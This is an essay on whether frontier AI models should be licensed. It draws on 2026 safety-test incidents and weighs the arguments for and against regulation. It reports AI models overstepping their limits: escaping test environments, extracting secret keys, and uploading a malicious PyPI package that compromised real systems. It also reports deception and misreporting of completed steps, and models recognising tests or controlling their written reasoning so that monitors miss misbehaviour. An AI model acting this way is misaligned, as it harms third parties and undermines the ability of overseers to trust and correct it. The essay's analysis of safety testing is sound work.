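In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then wrote a test in which the model faces extremely difficult security puzzles but could get an answer more easily by attacking a forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the actual puzzle only 1.3% of the time.

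In another test, the model was doing office work and had just met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI wrote this test after training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running program and used it to read workplace messages without asking for permission.

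Astra behaved better than its predecessor on these tests, but worse on one that AISI ran. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In some attempts it used fake identities and offered malicious code to public software projects, though every action took place inside the simulation.

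Both rankings can be right, because the tests covered different situations. The instructions also made a large difference. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. So the operating conditions for a general-purpose model have to include what its users tell it, which a developer can influence but not control.

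### Limited release, then general release

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and paying customers would get it "over the coming days". A few days is very short for supervised practice. By comparison, Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months.

The more lasting restriction limits who may use which abilities. Under a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI gives approved security workers a version with looser safeguards. In a test that asked for demonstrations that a flaw could be exploited, this version completed 92% of requests and the standard version completed 2.4%. The restriction resembles a scope of practice, except that what the model may do depends on the user's credentials as well as its own.

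After release, a monitoring program reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss some cases or intervene too late to prevent harm.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it usually announces new products.

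GPT-6.1 Astra failed on behaviour rather than ability. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows people's intentions. According to the Journal's account in *OpenAI Reportedly Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra* (Yang, 2026), from the Chinese news site DoNews, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which steps it had completed. It also went ahead without users' permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky.

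GPT-6.1 would probably have passed if it had been tested only for competence. The decision shows that a behaviour test can stop a release, at least when a company chooses to act on the result.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. This time paying customers and developers got access to the model on the first day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

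*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary of its safety findings, which compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The summary does not describe a fix for GPT-6.1 or compare that model with GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is uncomfortably close to one of the faults reported in GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak in some ways, and adjusted what the model refuses.

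GPT-6.2 may well be much more honest than GPT-6.1. Outsiders can't check this without GPT-6.1's scores and the pass mark it missed. The retake problem applies here too, because a developer can keep training new versions until one passes.

### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, and a language model could learn to detect safety tests without anyone intending it. Its training text includes many descriptions of AI safety tests. During later training, developers penalise bad behaviour in exercises that often look artificial, with invented companies and unrealistically easy opportunities to misbehave. The model might learn to avoid forbidden shortcuts in general, or only in situations that resemble these exercises, and its score would be the same either way.

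Before Astra's release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the reasoning that the model writes out before acting and counted the runs in which it mentioned possibly being in a test. The proportion was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

In one of Apollo's exercises, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's score could understate how often it falsifies data when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose it never falsified data when it recognised the exercise. If it recognised half the runs, all 17 failures came from the other 5,000, a rate of 0.34%, which is still low. But if it recognised 99% of the runs, usually without mentioning it, the failures came from just 100 runs, a rate of 17%. The examiner would see the same overall score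 in both cases.

These are made-up recognition rates, and nobody has shown that Astra behaves well only when it suspects a test. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI's replay of real tasks partly addresses the problem of models recognizing tests, since real tasks look less like tests. A judging program asked to tell the original from Astra's replay picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not distinguish them. Astra still mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of replays. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better record, but Astra may have behaved better because it suspected tests without saying so.

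Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable. In one comparison, OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their written reasoning, such as avoiding the question they had to answer. Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model with Astra's level of control over its written reasoning could leave out its suspicion that it is being tested.

A certificate may show only that a model passed under conditions it could recognise as a test. Examiners can reduce this problem by using real tasks and reporting recognition rates alongside the scores, but they can't yet eliminate it.

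### When a model mistakes reality for a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests built by an outside firm. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The models were also not told which systems they could attack.

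In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real.

The other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company's name matched the fictional target's. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

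Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, before it had found the fourth case. At the time, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but it changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not change the model's behaviour much, even when the model acknowledged that it might do harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown pieces of the evidence in isolation were also much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

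Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this serious. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the scene was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet.

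The four incidents are a good reason for examiners to count bad behaviour in a simulation even if the model had said that it was only a simulation. Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real companies. A certificate that covers only situations the model believes are real would exclude the situation that caused the damage.

They also show that testing can be dangerous. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, as is normal when testers want to measure full ability. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models without these safeguards. A licensing scheme would have to approve the testing firms as well as the models.

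### Is the United States already licensing models?

No American law requires a licence to release a general-purpose model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and the company did. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and argued that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice.

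The argument is persuasive about the government's power. If the government can see a model early and force its maker to withdraw it, a careful company will want approval first, whatever the order calls the process. But the process lacks most of the features of the other licences described so far. Companies applying for a driverless permit in California or subject to the EU AI Act can read the rules. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Developers may therefore face something like a licence without knowing what they must do to keep it, and the public can't tell what government approval means.

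### The case for a formal licence

The simplest argument for a licence is that companies now judge for themselves whether their models pass. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 at some disadvantage to itself, but its own process would have allowed it to release the model without an outsider's consent. A competitor with the same test results might have done so. The people whose systems Claude attacked had not agreed to be involved, so the case for public protection is at least as strong as it is for medical licensing.

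A licence could also guarantee examiners more time, such as 30 days instead of the three Apollo had with Astra. A common set of tests would let buyers and officials compare models from different companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and would place evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

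The proposal covers more than release, which seems right because Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests, and some of the models involved were not yet on sale. A licence that took effect only on the day of release would have come too late for those models. The waiting period would be a serious constraint, since OpenAI took 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The case against

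David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford and newcomers can't. It deserves to be taken seriously because medieval guilds and some modern licensing boards have used similar powers to keep out competitors.

Testing can be expensive. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, excluding the cost of the attacking programs and staff. This is a small expense for OpenAI but might be a burden for a small company.

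Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a licence only for models with dangerous abilities. A start-up whose model can barely write a working attack would take a cheap ability test and would not need a licence. Any company that could afford to train a model like Astra could probably afford to test it. It would be harder to keep the established companies from writing the tests, because they employ many of the people who know how.

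A more basic objection is that the examination isn't good enough yet. A driving licence rests on long experience of what a road test can and can't show about a driver. Astra's examiners disagreed about whether it behaved better or worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic's examiners did not anticipate the most serious fault in Mythos 5. An official certificate might persuade hospitals and banks to trust a model more than the evidence justifies, and it could give the developer a defence when something goes wrong.

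This objection applies more strongly to some tests than to others. When Astra broke into a fully protected browser, it showed that it had the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. Examiners can therefore use ability tests to decide which models need strict safeguards, though a low score is weaker evidence. Behaviour tests are good at finding faults but poor at showing that none remain. Present evidence gives a government a stronger basis for requiring safeguards on a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability than for certifying that any model can be trusted.

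Even that narrower licence would need rules about changes. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. The model now had a different job with much less supervision, and a licensing authority would have to decide whether the old tests still counted.
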